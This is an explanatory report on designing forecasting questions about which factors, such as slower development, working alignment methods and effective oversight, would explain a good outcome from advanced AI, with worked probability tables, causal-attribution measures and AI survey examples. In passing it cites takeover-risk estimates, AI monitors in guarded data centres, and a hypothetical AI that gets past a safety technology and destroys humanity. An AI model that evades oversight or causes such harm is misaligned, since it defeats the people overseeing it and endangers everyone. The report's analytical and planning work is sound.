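# How to ask forecasters which factors would explain a good outcome from advanced AI

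## The question and a small example

Forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) have mostly covered when machines will match people at most kinds of work and how likely it is that the change ends in catastrophe. A less common exercise is to suppose that advanced AI arrives and no catastrophe follows, then ask which conditions helped and how probable it is that each of them did. Researchers may have found training methods that gave AI systems harmless goals. Governments may have slowed the work down, or people may have caught the dangerous systems and switched them off in time. The technology may have stalled, or everyone may have been lucky.

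In this report, the *good outcome* is the event to be explained, which is that advanced AI arrives without catastrophe, as the questionnaire defines catastrophe. A *factor* is anything that may or may not hold and that affects the chance of a good outcome. In *AI Survival Stories*, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2026) name four ways humanity might survive: scientific barriers keep AI systems from becoming extremely powerful; humanity bans the research; powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying us; or people reliably detect and disable the systems that aim to destroy us. The definition of the outcome matters for all four. Cappelen and colleagues count extinction, near-extinction and the loss of human autonomy as failures, but not a world in which AI systems hold political control and leave people considerable freedom in their own lives. A forecaster who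 considers that world a catastrophe will give different answers about what would have prevented catastrophe.

A questionnaire writer can ask about factors in four main ways. The first is an *exclusive list* of scenarios, exactly one of which can count as true, so the probabilities sum to 100%. Eliezer Yudkowsky's market *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, on the trading site Manifold, takes this form. The second is a set of *separate yes/no questions*, one per factor, whose probabilities need not sum to 100%. The third is a *conditional tree*, in which the questions branch and the forecaster answers each one assuming that earlier events did or did not happen. The fourth is to ask about causes directly, for instance how likely it is that things would have gone badly without a slowdown.

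### Overlap, interaction and shared causes

If factors were rivals, like candidates for a single post, the exclusive list would serve every purpose. They seldom are.

Two factors *overlap* when both can hold in the same future. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a castaway to whom two shipping companies each send a boat. The castaway boards the first company's boat. In a narrow sense, the castaway survived because of the first company. In a broad sense, the second company deserves a mention because it also sent a boat. The four routes to survival that Cappelen and colleagues describe can overlap in the same way. For example, scientific barriers may put very powerful AI out of reach while governments, not knowing this, ban it. They treat the choice between the two senses as harmless, and it is harmless for their purpose. They want the overall chance of survival, so they need only the chance that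 the second boat comes if the first does not. The choice matters more to someone who wants to know what *explained* the survival.

Two factors *interact* when the good that one does depends on the other. Sometimes one factor can replace another. According to the forum post *We need breadth-first AI safety plans*, Google's safety plan of April 2025 can work if either the company manages to align an early "bootstrapper" system or misalignment is easy to spot. The post favors conditions that can replace each other, but it also lists eight conditions on which Google's plan depends and argues that the whole plan fails if any one of them does. Sometimes one factor helps another. For example, a dependable way to read an AI system's intentions would make it much easier to decide which systems to release.

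One factor can also undermine another. Cappelen and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which, in 2030, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Because the city survives, nobody feels any urgency about halting further development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. Without the safeguard, the loss of the city might have led to a ban. Cappelen and colleagues concede that the size of this effect is hard to estimate and that the case gives no general reason to let accidents happen. Still, it shows a problem with scoring each factor separately and adding up the scores.

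A *shared cause* is a third condition that raises or lowers the chances of two factors together. It can greatly change the probability of an outcome that depends on both. Suppose, following an example in Dung and Mai's *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), that ten safeguards protect against the same disaster, that each fails with probability 0.1, and that the disaster happens only if all ten fail. If the failures are independent, the chance of disaster is 0.1 to the tenth power, or one in ten billion. If whatever defeats one safeguard defeats them all, the chance is one in ten, and nine of the safeguards add no protection. Dung and Mai examined seven techniques for making AI systems safe and seven conditions under which such techniques may fail, and tentatively concluded that many of these conditions are common to several techniques. One is an unwillingness to accept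 the "safety tax", the cost in money or performance of making a system safe. Their analysis includes no measured failure rates, so it supports the claim that failures go together better than it supports any figure for how closely. Cappelen and colleagues give another example of a shared cause. If AI systems and people compete for resources and control, that conflict makes the systems harder to align and harder to oversee.

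Slower development is the most important shared cause here, and the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* shows in detail how it could work. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, and its scenario, known as Plan A, is a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the United States and China hold back superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond the best human minds, from 2030 to 2040. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains the mechanism in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the mid-2030s the two governments pause at systems about as capable as the top human experts. They keep these systems in guarded data centres, where AI systems from other companies and countries monitor them and report anything suspicious to people. During the pause, the expert-level systems do research on alignment, which means giving AI the goals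 its makers intend. Without a race, developers also have no reason to rush towards systems whose reasoning people can't read. The slowdown therefore allows time for alignment research and makes oversight easier. A historian in that future would find all three factors present and would struggle to tell which of them explained the good outcome.

### Probability, conditional probability and dependence

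A probability is a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true), and 0.4 is the same as 40%. For a question about events that can't be repeated, like this one, a probability measures how strongly a forecaster believes something.

A *conditional probability* is the probability of one thing supposing, or "given", that another is true. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Plan A puts the chance that it or something like it happens at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo cites a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even given Plan A. To find the probability that two things both happen, we multiply the probability of one by the probability of the other given the first. The probability of Plan A followed by catastrophe is therefore between 0.05 × 0.15, which is 0.75%, and 0.20 × 0.15, which is 3%. To find the overall chance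 of catastrophe, we would also need the chance of catastrophe without Plan A, a case that has a probability of at least 80% on these numbers.

Two events are *independent* if learning that one happened doesn't change the probability of the other. Otherwise they are *dependent*. It is safe to multiply their plain probabilities and ignore the "given" only if the events are independent. Dung and Mai get one in ten billion by multiplying as if the safeguards were independent, and one in ten by assuming the most extreme dependence possible.

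### Three factors, eight combinations

Now take an imaginary forecaster who believes that only three factors matter. The numbers are inventions, small enough to check by hand.

- *Slower development* (S): governments or companies slow the arrival of the most powerful systems. Probability 0.4.
- *Alignment methods work* (A): training gives powerful systems goals that do not lead them to cause a catastrophe. Probability 0.7 given S, and 0.3 without it.
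- *Oversight works* (O): people catch dangerous systems before they do great harm. Probability 0.6 given S, and 0.2 without it.

Once the forecaster knows whether development was slow, A and O are independent, so learning more about alignment would not change their forecast about oversight. The outcome is good exactly when A, O, or both hold. Slower development affects the outcome only through A and O.

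Three factors that each hold or fail make eight combinations. A *combination table* lists each combination's probability and the chance of a good outcome in that combination. In this example that chance is always 1 or 0, so we can write "good" or "bad" instead.

| Slower development (S) | Alignment works (A) | Oversight works (O) | Calculation | Probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.6 | 0.168 | good |
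| yes | yes | no | 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.4 | 0.112 | good |
| yes | no | yes | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.6 | 0.072 | good |
| yes | no | no | 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.4 | 0.048 | bad |
| no | yes | yes | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 | 0.036 | good |
| no | yes | no | 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8 | 0.144 | good |
| no | no | yes | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.2 | 0.084 | good |
| no | no | no | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8 | 0.336 | bad |

The eight probabilities sum to 1. Every other figure comes from adding up the right rows:

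| Event | Rows added | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment works, P(A) | 0.168 + 0.112 + 0.036 + 0.144 | 0.46 |
| Oversight works, P(O) | 0.168 + 0.072 + 0.036 + 0.084 | 0.36 |
| Both work | 0.168 + 0.036 | 0.204 |
| Alignment alone works | 0.112 + 0.144 | 0.256 |
| Oversight alone works | 0.072 + 0.084 | 0.156 |
| Neither works | 0.048 + 0.336 | 0.384 |
| Good outcome, P(good) | 0.204 + 0.256 + 0.156 | 0.616 |

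P(A) and P(O) add up to 0.82, more than the 0.616 chance of a good outcome, because futures in which both work are counted twice. Subtracting the overlap, 0.204, gives 0.616.

Oversight and alignment interact because the forecaster believes that either one is enough for a good outcome. Alignment therefore affects the outcome only when oversight fails, and then it fully determines the outcome. If the forecaster instead believed that a good outcome needs both, the same eight probabilities would give a chance of only 0.204.

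A and O are dependent because they share a cause, although neither affects the other. If alignment works, the probability that oversight works is 0.204 / 0.46, about 0.44. If alignment fails, it is 0.156 / 0.54, about 0.29. Success in alignment is evidence that development was slow, and slow development favours oversight. A forecaster who overlooked this and multiplied the separate chances of failure (0.54 × 0.64) would put the chance that both safeguards fail at 0.346, when it is 0.384. This is Dung and Mai's error on a small scale, and it also leads to too much confidence.

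The original question takes the good outcome as given, so we keep only the six good rows and divide by their total, 0.616. The probability that alignment worked rises from 0.46 to about 0.75. For oversight it rises from 0.36 to 0.58, and for slower development from 0.4 to 0.57 (0.352 / 0.616). The three answers sum to about 190%, which is not a mistake by the forecaster, because more than one factor can hold in the same future. These probabilities tell us how likely it is that each factor *held*, but not whether it contributed to the outcome. In the futures where alignment and oversight both work, for example, neither is a *but-for cause*, a factor without which the outcome would not have happened.

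### Who wants the answer, and which number

People who plan have reasons to ask about success as well as failure. Hobbhahn, Räuker and colleagues sketched stories in which the arrival of transformative AI goes well because they think such stories clarify goals and lead to concrete plans. In one group of stories, alignment is hard, but governance and technical work together succeed. The UK Government's *AI Scenarios 2030* offers policymakers a set of possible futures to plan with. Plans differ depending on which factor someone is counting on. Cappelen and colleagues argue that someone who hopes for a ban should prepare to use accidents to win one, that someone who counts on oversight should fund tools to detect and disable bad systems, and that someone who counts on alignment has a reason to treat AI systems well, as partners. But the question "how likely is each factor?" is too vague for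 most of these people.

A policymaker considering a slowdown should compare the chance of a good outcome with and without it. In the example, these chances are 0.352 / 0.4 = 0.88 and 0.264 / 0.6 = 0.44, so slower development doubles the chance of a good outcome. The comparison can guide policy only if the slowdown itself causes the difference, as the example assumes. In the real world, a government able to arrange a slowdown might also be good at oversight for other reasons, and then the comparison would overstate the slowdown's effect.

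A funder comparing proposals needs to know how much each would add to the chance of a good outcome. Suppose a grant would raise the chance that alignment works by ten percentage points, whether or not development is slow. It helps only where oversight fails, which has probability 0.64, so it adds 0.064 to the chance of a good outcome. The same improvement in oversight helps only where alignment fails, and adds 0.054. Raising the chance of a slowdown by ten points adds 0.1 × (0.88 − 0.44), or 0.044. Real grants differ in cost and in their odds of success, but it remains true that a safeguard helps where the others fail. Dung and Mai similarly conclude that research should often prioritize a technique that fails in different circumstances from the rest over a more reliable one that fails along with them.

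Researchers choosing what to work on have to consider which future they are preparing for. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, estimates the risk of an AI takeover at 7% in a world with strong international cooperation and ten years for safety work, and at 75% in one with almost no dedicated effort. After weighing how likely and how dangerous each world is, Greenblatt recommends putting most effort into two of the less favourable ones, where a leading company has a few months to spare or a small team inside it has little backing. The running example also gives a reason to prepare for a less favourable world. Oversight fails with probability 0.4 if development slows and 0.8 if it does not, so raising the chance that alignment works by one percentage point is worth twice as much without the slowdown. This assumes that the increase takes no more effort to achieve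 without the slowdown, which is far from certain because researchers would have less time.

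## Deciding what "contributed" means

The forecaster in the running example could truthfully give at least three answers when asked how much alignment methods contributed to a good outcome. Given a good outcome, there is a 75% chance that alignment worked and a 42% chance that it was a but-for cause. Under the best-known rule for dividing credit, its share is 58%. All three answers follow from the same beliefs and differ only in what "contributed" means. The asker therefore has to choose a causal quantity before choosing a format. For example, a list whose entries must sum to 100% suits only a quantity that sums to 100% across factors.

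| Question, given a good outcome | Slower development | Alignment | Oversight | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the factor hold? | 57% | 75% | 58% | 190% |
| Would the outcome have been bad without it? | 29% | 42% | 25% | 95% |
| Which safeguard did the work? | – | 75% | 25% | 100% |
| How should the two safeguards share the credit? | – | 58% | 42% | 100% |
| How should all three factors share the credit? | 18% | 49% | 33% | 100% |

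(The second row seems to sum to 96% only because of rounding. Its 29% assumes that slower development never hurts. The third row assumes that oversight has nothing to do when alignment works.)

If the question left "contributed" undefined, respondents would use their everyday sense of "cause", which depends on more than probabilities. In *Causal Judgment and Moral Judgment*, Knobe and Fraser (2008) told people about a receptionist who runs out of pens after an administrative assistant, who is allowed to take them, and a professor, who is not, each take one. People tended to say that the professor caused the problem, although both had done the same thing. Similarly, a forecaster who sees alignment research as a company's duty and a slowdown as extraordinary might give the slowdown extra credit.

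### Present, or needed

The presence of a factor is the easiest quantity to define, but it is the weakest evidence of a contribution. It is P(factor holds and outcome good) / P(outcome good), which for alignment is 0.46 / 0.616, or 75%. If diplomats held a signing ceremony when, and only when, development slowed, the ceremony would score 57%, the same as the slowdown, even if it changed nothing.

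The but-for share has a stricter numerator, which is the probability that the factor held and the outcome was good but would have been bad without the factor. Alignment meets this condition in the futures where it worked and oversight did not, so its share is 0.256 / 0.616, or 42%. Oversight's share is 0.156 / 0.616, or 25%. In the remaining 33% of good outcomes (0.204 / 0.616), both safeguards worked and either would have been enough, so neither is a but-for cause. This is called *overdetermination*.

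The combination table isn't enough to calculate the but-for share of slower development. It gives the chance of a good outcome with a slowdown (88%) and without one (44%), but not whether the same futures would go well both ways. If a slowdown never hurts, every future that would go well without it also goes well with it. The slowdown then changes the outcome from bad to good in a further 44% of futures, and its but-for share is 0.4 × 0.44 / 0.616, or 29%. But a slowdown might sometimes hurt, for instance by handing the lead to a careless developer. To reach the same 88%, it would then have to prevent more bad outcomes to make up for the ones it caused. At most, it could prevent all of the 56% that would otherwise occur, which would raise its share to 36%.

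A slowdown can also be necessary for a good outcome in futures where neither safeguard is. Suppose that slower development never causes either safeguard to fail and that its effects on the two are independent. Alignment then works only because of the slowdown in 40% of slowed futures (70% minus 30%), and so does oversight (60% minus 20%). Both safeguards depend on the slowdown in 16% of slowed futures, which is 6.4% of all futures and about a tenth of the good ones. In these futures, either safeguard alone would have been enough, but both would have failed at the faster pace. Forecasters asked only about the safeguards, one at a time, would identify no but-for cause.

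### Learning of a failure and causing one

"What if alignment had failed?" can mean three things, and the forecaster's chance of a good outcome is different for each.

If the forecaster *learns* that alignment failed, the chance of a good outcome is 0.156 / 0.54, or 29%. If someone *makes* it fail, the chance is 36%. The chances differ because slower development affects both safeguards. Learning of a failure is evidence that development was fast, so it lowers the probability of a slowdown from 40% to 22% (0.12 / 0.54), and oversight works less often without a slowdown. A failure that someone causes from outside isn't evidence about the speed of development, so the probability of a slowdown stays at 40%, and oversight works with probability 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.36. The computer scientist Judea Pearl marks the second case with a "do" operator, so P(good | alignment fails) is 0.29 and P(good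 | do(alignment fails)) is 0.36.

The third reading starts from a future in which alignment worked, then removes that success. Because alignment's success was evidence of a slowdown, oversight is more likely than usual to have been working too. Its probability is 0.204 / 0.46, or 44%. The but-for test needs this reading because it starts from what happened.

Asked "if alignment methods fail, how likely is a good outcome?", a careful forecaster will answer 29%. Comparing that with the 100% chance when alignment works overstates how much alignment contributes. The wording "Suppose the methods fail for a reason that has nothing to do with how fast development went" is closer to the second reading. For slower development, learning that it happened and causing it to happen give the same 44%, but only because nothing in the example influences whether development slows.

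### Necessity and sufficiency

Pearl (1999), in *Probabilities of Causation*, distinguished two senses of "cause". The *probability of necessity* is the chance that the outcome would not have happened without the factor, given that both occurred. The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that the factor would have brought about the outcome, given that both were absent. Pearl also defined the probability that a factor is both necessary and sufficient, meaning that the outcome would be good with it and bad without it. Here are all three for the example, again supposing that slower development never hurts.

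| Factor | Necessity | Sufficiency | Necessary and sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower development | 50% | 79% | 44% |
| Alignment | 56% | 100% | 64% |
| Oversight | 43% | 100% | 54% |

Alignment's necessity is 56%, while its but-for share is 42%. Necessity covers only the good outcomes in which alignment worked, and the but-for share covers all good outcomes. Multiplying 56% by the 75% chance that alignment worked, given a good outcome, gives 42%. A question about but-for causes should therefore specify which futures the forecaster should consider.

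A historian or a court would want necessity, since both ask whether something that happened would have happened anyway. Someone facing a future that is going badly would want sufficiency. A funder would want the last column, because a grant that raises a factor's chance by ten percentage points, whatever else is true, adds a tenth of that column's figure to the chance of a good outcome. By this calculation, the three grants in the first section are worth 0.064, 0.054 and 0.044.

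Necessity depends on what would have happened in a future that never occurred, so nobody can observe it directly. Tian and Pearl (2000) worked out when it follows from quantities that an observer or an experimenter could measure. They use two conditions. *Exogeneity* means, roughly, that the factor and the outcome have no shared cause, so that learning about the factor and setting it come to the same thing. *Monotonicity* means that the factor never prevents the outcome. With both in place,

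necessity = [P(good | factor) − P(good | no factor)] / P(good | factor).

For slower development that is (0.88 − 0.44) / 0.88, or 50%. For alignment the same formula would give (1 − 0.29) / 1, or 71%, which is too high because slower development affects oversight as well. When monotonicity holds and exogeneity fails, Tian and Pearl add a correction:

[P(good | no factor) − P(good if the factor is made to fail)] / P(factor and good).

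For alignment, the correction is (0.29 − 0.36) / 0.46, or about −15 percentage points, which lowers 71% to the correct answer of 56%. If exogeneity holds but monotonicity may not, the mathematics gives only a range. For slower development, that range is 50% to 64% of the good outcomes that had a slowdown, or 29% to 36% of all good outcomes. Anyone who wants a single figure has to ask forecasters whether a slowdown could backfire, and how often.

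### Which safeguard did the work

Philosophers have long complained that the but-for test finds no cause in cases of overdetermination, where more than one factor would have been enough to produce the outcome. *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern, 2020) uses a standard example from the philosopher David Lewis. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock gets there first. If Suzy hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so Suzy's throw is not a but-for cause, even though almost everyone would say that she broke it.

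Halpern and Pearl (2005), in *Causes and Explanations*, tried to capture that judgment with a definition of *actual cause*. They describe a situation with variables and *structural equations*, each of which fixes the value of one variable from the values of others. An intervention replaces one equation with a chosen value and leaves the rest alone. Alrajeh and colleagues use a version that Halpern later revised. It has three conditions:

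1. The factor held and the outcome happened.
2. If we hold some set of other variables at the values they actually had (the set may be empty), changing the factor changes the outcome.
3. The proposed cause contains nothing superfluous.

The second condition distinguishes Suzy's throw from Billy's. Billy's rock never touched the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle doesn't break. Holding facts fixed in this way never makes the outcome depend on Billy's throw, so only Suzy's counts.

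The verdict depends on what the model includes. If its only equation for the bottle is "it breaks if either of them throws", the two throws are interchangeable and no definition could favour Suzy. The model needs a variable for whose rock hit. The running example has the same gap. "The outcome is good if alignment or oversight works" treats the two alike, and where both worked, Halpern's revised definition makes the pair of them the cause, with each safeguard a part of it. (The 2005 definition makes each a cause in its own right.)

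If oversight protects people by catching dangerous systems, it has none to catch where alignment works. If we hold fixed the fact that overseers caught nothing, alignment is the actual cause in those cases and oversight, like Billy, is a bystander. Alignment then caused the good outcome in 75% of cases and oversight in 25%. Those figures would change if, for example, overseers caught a flawed early system and its makers used what they found to align the next one. Anyone who wants to know the actual causes therefore has to ask about mechanisms as well as probabilities.

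A factor either is or isn't an actual cause, but people often want degrees. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, defined a factor's *degree of responsibility* as 1 / (k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the factor a but-for cause. In their voting example, if a candidate wins 6–5, each of the six supporters has responsibility 1. If the candidate wins 11–0, each supporter has responsibility 1/6, because five other votes would have to switch before any one vote mattered. In the running example, a safeguard that worked alone has responsibility 1. If both safeguards worked, each has responsibility 1/2, because the other would have to fail before it became a but-for cause. These degrees need not sum to 1. In the 11–0 vote, they sum to 11/6.

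The but-for test still belongs in a questionnaire. In overdetermined cases, its result sounds wrong as a description of what each factor did, but it is correct for a decision, since losing one of two working safeguards would not have changed the outcome. Asking about sets of factors as well as single ones would account for the missing third of good outcomes, because removing both safeguards would have undone every good outcome in the example. Alrajeh and colleagues likewise define an intervention as the smallest set of changes that would undo the outcome. They prove that every such set contains an actual cause, and that every actual cause belongs to such a set. They also note that researchers largely agree on how to define an intervention but disagree on how to define a cause.

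Two other objections to the but-for test are easier to answer. One is that it counts too many things as contributing, even the invention of the transistor, without which advanced AI would not have gone well either. A questionnaire avoids this by listing the factors to be judged. The other is that "without a slowdown" is vague, since it could mean development at the ordinary pace or an all-out race, so the asker has to specify the alternative in the question. This won't make the answer any easier to settle afterwards, because nobody can observe what would have happened under that alternative.

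### Why the fractions need not sum to 100%

Epidemiologists have worked with but-for shares since the 1950s, when Morton Levin estimated how much lung cancer was due to smoking. Their *population attributable fraction* is

[P(outcome) − P(outcome if nobody had the factor)] / P(outcome).

The same arithmetic works for a good outcome. It gives (0.616 − 0.36) / 0.616 = 42% for alignment, (0.616 − 0.46) / 0.616 = 25% for oversight, and (0.616 − 0.44) / 0.616 = 29% for slower development. These match the but-for shares, as they do whenever the factor never prevents the outcome. In that case, an asker can skip the awkward question about what would have happened and ask for two ordinary forecasts, the chance of a good outcome and the chance of one if the factor is made to fail.

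The three fractions are not shares of a whole, although they sum to 95%. The sum leaves out the overdetermined cases for the two safeguards, and it counts some futures twice, once for a safeguard and once for the slowdown behind it. It comes close to 100% only because these two errors cancel almost exactly.

If a good outcome instead needs both alignment and oversight, and every other belief stays the same, its chance falls to 0.204. If either safeguard fails, the chance is zero, so each has an attributable fraction of 100%. Without a slowdown the chance would be 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06, so slower development has a fraction of (0.204 − 0.06) / 0.204, or 71%. The three fractions add up to 271%, even though each is correct.

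The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman explained such totals in *Causes* (1976) by picturing a *sufficient cause* as a pie whose slices are conditions that together guarantee the disease. If any slice is missing, that pie produces no cases, so each slice accounts for 100% of the cases the pie produces. A common illustration is phenylketonuria, an inherited disorder that damages the brain only when a child has both the genetic defect and a normal amount of the amino acid phenylalanine in the diet. Changing either the gene or the diet would prevent the damage, so genes account for all of it and so does diet. An asker who forced these two shares to sum to 100% would make at least one of them false.

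Attributable fractions can also be too low. Greenland and Robins (1988) pointed out that the share of cases that would disappear without a factor (the excess fraction) can be smaller than the share in which the factor played a part (the etiologic fraction). If alignment acts before oversight has anything to do, alignment's excess fraction is 42% and its etiologic fraction is 75%, because the etiologic fraction also includes the third of cases that are overdetermined.

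### Dividing the credit

Sometimes the asker does need shares that sum to 100%, perhaps to divide a prize or draw a chart. The usual tool is the *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide the winnings of a game among cooperating players. A player's Shapley value is the average amount the player adds to the total on joining, taken over every order in which the players could join one at a time. Shapley proved that this is the only rule that divides the whole total, treats interchangeable players alike, gives nothing to a player who never adds anything, and gives each player the same amount whether two games are divided separately or together.

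Here, the total is the chance of a good outcome, and an absent safeguard is one that someone has made to fail. The chance is 0 with neither safeguard, 0.46 with alignment alone, 0.36 with oversight alone, and 0.616 with both. Alignment adds 0.46 if it is added first and 0.256 if it is added second, an average of 0.358, which is 58% of 0.616. Oversight adds 0.36 or 0.156, an average of 0.258, or 42%. Assigning credit for each good outcome separately gives the same result if a safeguard that worked alone gets all the credit and two that both worked get half each.

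This division gives slower development no share. We can include it as a third player whose absence lowers each safeguard's chance of working to what it would be without a slowdown. If it joins first, it adds nothing, because there is no safeguard for it to help. It adds 0.16 if it joins second and 0.176 if it joins last. The average is 0.112, or 18% of the total. Alignment's share then falls from 58% to 49%, and oversight's from 42% to 33%.

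The main objection is that the shares depend on which factors are on the list, even when the forecaster's beliefs about the world stay the same. If we split oversight into "detecting dangerous systems" and "shutting them down", both of which oversight needs, alignment's share rises from 58% in the two-safeguard division to 64%. If we instead split it into oversight by companies and oversight by governments, each enough alone and both working whenever oversight works, alignment's share falls to 53%. The usual reply is to divide the credit among groups first and then within each group, as the game theorist Guillermo Owen proposed in 1977. Alignment then keeps its 58% however finely we split oversight. But somebody still has to choose the groups, and a forecaster who disagrees with that choice will object to the resulting shares.

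Critics also object to averaging over orders that could not occur. A slowdown comes before the alignment research it makes time for, so they see no reason to count the orders in which it joins last. Some researchers accept this objection and keep only the orders in which causes come before their effects. In the example, that would give slower development no credit, which seems worse, since it is a but-for cause of 29% of good outcomes. The plain average gives it some credit because it counts what the slowdown adds in every position.

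The most important objection for policy is that a share of credit does not predict the effect of any action. Alignment has 58% of the credit, but making it fail would remove only 42% of the chance of a good outcome. If both safeguards were needed, each would have a 50% share, and making either fail would remove the whole chance. Defenders of the Shapley value can answer that it is a convention for dividing something up and was never meant for setting budgets, and that the asker can publish the but-for figures beside it. Both come from the same few forecasts, so there is no reason to ask anyone for a Shapley value directly.

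### The halved-input question in AI surveys

Surveys of AI researchers already include a but-for question, though it concerns past progress in AI and not safety. The research group AI Impacts first asked it in its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), which surveyed authors from two leading machine-learning conferences. One part asked how much less AI capabilities would have advanced if researchers had put in half as much effort during the previous ten years. Three other parts asked the same about halving the effort put into training datasets, the funding, or the progress in algorithms. The fifth asked respondents to suppose that the cost of computing had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of the actual 20. Each respondent saw three of the five parts, chosen at random, and each part drew between 59 and 71 answers. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) repeated the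 question.

| Input | Median loss of progress, 2016 | Median loss of progress, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher effort | 30% | 25% |
| Cheaper computing | 50% | 60% |
| Training datasets | 40% | 50% |
| Funding | 40% | 35% |
| Algorithms | 50% | 50% |

The latest edition with published results, from October 2023, was much larger. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports 2,778 responses from 18,459 working addresses, though only a random subset of respondents saw most questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) gives the results for this question as a chart, without a table of medians. Respondents again thought cheaper computing had mattered most. The preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) adds that researcher effort and algorithms came lowest, which for algorithms would be a fall from first or second place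 in the earlier rounds. AI Impacts' *FAQ* mentions a 2024 round with results still to come, and a review, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (April 2026), still takes its figures for AI researchers from the 2023 edition.

The medians for 2022 sum to 220%. They come from different people, so the sum isn't any one person's estimate, but one person could hold all five views without contradiction. If the inputs multiply, losing 25%, 60%, 50%, 35% and 50% in turn leaves 0.75 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.65 × 0.5 of the progress, or about 5%, so cutting all five together would reduce progress by about 95%. Each estimate can be right by itself for the same reason that genes and diet can each account for all of a disease.

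The question states how large a change to imagine, which other askers could copy, because "half as much" is much easier to picture than "without". But the changes are not the same size. Halving the fall in computing costs on a logarithmic scale leaves computing four times as expensive, while the other parts only halve an input, so computing may have ranked first partly because its cut was bigger. The sample answers in the 2016 wording also differed, and people often drift towards a number they have just seen. The part on computing offered 75 and 20, the part on researchers 50 and 20, and the remaining three only 20. Grace and colleagues also found far more answers of exactly 0% and 100% in 2023 than they expected, and suspect that some respondents misunderstood the question.

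Asking respondents to suppose half the funding leaves open whether laboratories also hired fewer researchers and bought less hardware, or whether these stayed as they were. The same ambiguity would seriously distort answers to a question about a good outcome. The forecaster in the running example looks back on a good outcome that followed a slowdown and considers whether it would have been good at the faster pace. The chance is 50% if alignment and oversight may change along with the pace, but 100% if they stay exactly as they were, because slower development improves the outcome only through its effects on them.

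## Asking for one scenario from an exclusive list

To write an exclusive list, the asker supposes that the outcome has happened, names several scenarios that might explain it, adds an option for everything else, and tells respondents to divide 100% among them. The list also needs a rule for futures that fit more than one scenario, and that rule can change the answers as much as a real difference of opinion would.

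Respondents can answer such a list quickly, since five scenarios and a catch-all need only six numbers, while a combination table for five factors has 32 rows. Respondents also have to compare the scenarios, because giving more probability to one means giving less to another. Someone answering separate yes/no questions can rate every factor at 70% without saying which matters most, and the answers can contradict each other. For instance, Manifold's *If Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) has an okay outcome* has a separate yes/no price for each of 13 tags. Its 25 traders put "brakes hit" at 52% and "brakes not hit" at 28%, although it seems one or the other must be true.

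An exclusive list works very well when the scenarios exclude one another, as in a question about which company will be first to build a certain system, but it causes problems when the scenarios overlap.

### One set of beliefs, three answers

Suppose the forecaster in the running example sees a list with two named options, "alignment methods worked" and "oversight worked", plus a catch-all. The catch-all gets 0%, because this forecaster believes that a good outcome needs at least one of the two. Alignment alone worked in 42% of good outcomes, oversight alone in 25%, and both in 33%. The list has no option for both, so the forecaster has to assign that 33% to the options it does have.

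| Where futures with both safeguards go | Alignment | Oversight |
|---|---|---|
| All to alignment | 75% | 25% |
| Split equally | 58% | 42% |
| All to oversight | 42% | 58% |

Assigning ties to oversight reverses the ranking, even though the forecaster's beliefs haven't changed. The choice of tie rule is a choice of which causal quantity to measure. Assigning ties to alignment reproduces the last section's answer to which safeguard actually caused the good outcome, and splitting them equally reproduces the Shapley values. No tie rule can give the but-for shares, 42% and 25%, because they sum to 67%, not 100%.

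If the asker states no rule, respondents will make up their own. If 300 people all held exactly these beliefs and 100 adopted each rule, their answers for alignment would range from 42% to 75%, and a reader of the results would conclude they disagreed about AI.

A longer list makes the answers depend more on the rule for choosing among options that fit the same outcome. If we add "slower development" as a third option, 63% of good outcomes fit at least two options. Slower development could receive as little as 0%, because it never produces a good outcome without alignment or oversight, or as much as 57%. Alignment could receive between 23% and 75%, and oversight between 14% and 58%.

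### Ways to handle the overlap

The asker can rank the options and tell respondents to count each future under the highest-ranked option that fits it. An option's share is then the probability, given a good outcome, that it held and every option ranked above it did not. If alignment is ranked first, the shares are 75% for alignment and 25% for oversight. This rule is the easiest to state exactly, but it makes the labels misleading, because "oversight worked" now means "oversight worked and alignment did not". A reader who sees 25% beside that label may not realize that the forecaster puts the chance that oversight worked at 58%.

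Scenarios can be ranked by time, so that forecasters choose whichever would happen first. Scott Alexander seems to have had something like this in mind in Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*. He expected researchers to rate human misuse of AI above more speculative disasters, because misuse could destroy the world before those disasters could happen. Timing is a sensible basis for ranking catastrophes, since one catastrophe tends to preclude later ones. It suits safeguards less well, since two safeguards can both operate for years before anyone declares the outcome good.

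The asker can also use priority orders to infer the probability that both safeguards worked, without asking anyone to estimate it directly. Half the respondents get a list that ranks alignment first, and the other half get one that ranks oversight first. In the example, alignment would average 75% in the first group and 42% in the second, so the probability that both worked is the difference, 33%. The method needs two groups with the same beliefs on average, so it suits a large survey with random assignment better than a panel of ten.

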